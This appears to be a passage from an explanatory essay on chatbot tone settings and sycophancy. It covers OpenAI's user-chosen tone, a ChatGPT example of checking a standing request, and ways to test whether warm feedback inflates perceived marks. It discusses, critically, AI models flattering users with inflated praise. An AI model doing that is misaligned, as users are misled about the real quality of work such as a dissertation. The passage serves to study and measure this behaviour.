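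Letting users choose the tone suits people who know whether they want encouragement or fewer compliments. OpenAI's current rules favor this approach by letting the user's preferences decide the manner. The risk is that somebody asks for enthusiasm, forgets, and months later asks whether his dissertation is ready. An example in Clubic suggests a solution. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, it checks once whether he wants to make an exception and then orders it. It doesn't check when he wants cupcakes for his child's class. A chatbot could similarly apply a standing request for enthusiasm only to casual drafts, and check with the user before judging a dissertation.

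A tone setting should change the wording of feedback but not its verdict. A developer could test this by showing readers comments on the same essay in either a warm or a plain tone and asking them to estimate the mark the commenter had in mind. If those who saw the warm version guessed 75% and the others guessed 60%, the setting would be changing what people believe about their work, not just the tone. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested no remedies, but a developer could use their formula to check whether praise had become less excessive after a change. The formula wouldn't replace asking readers, because it measures what the model writes, not how much of it people believe.
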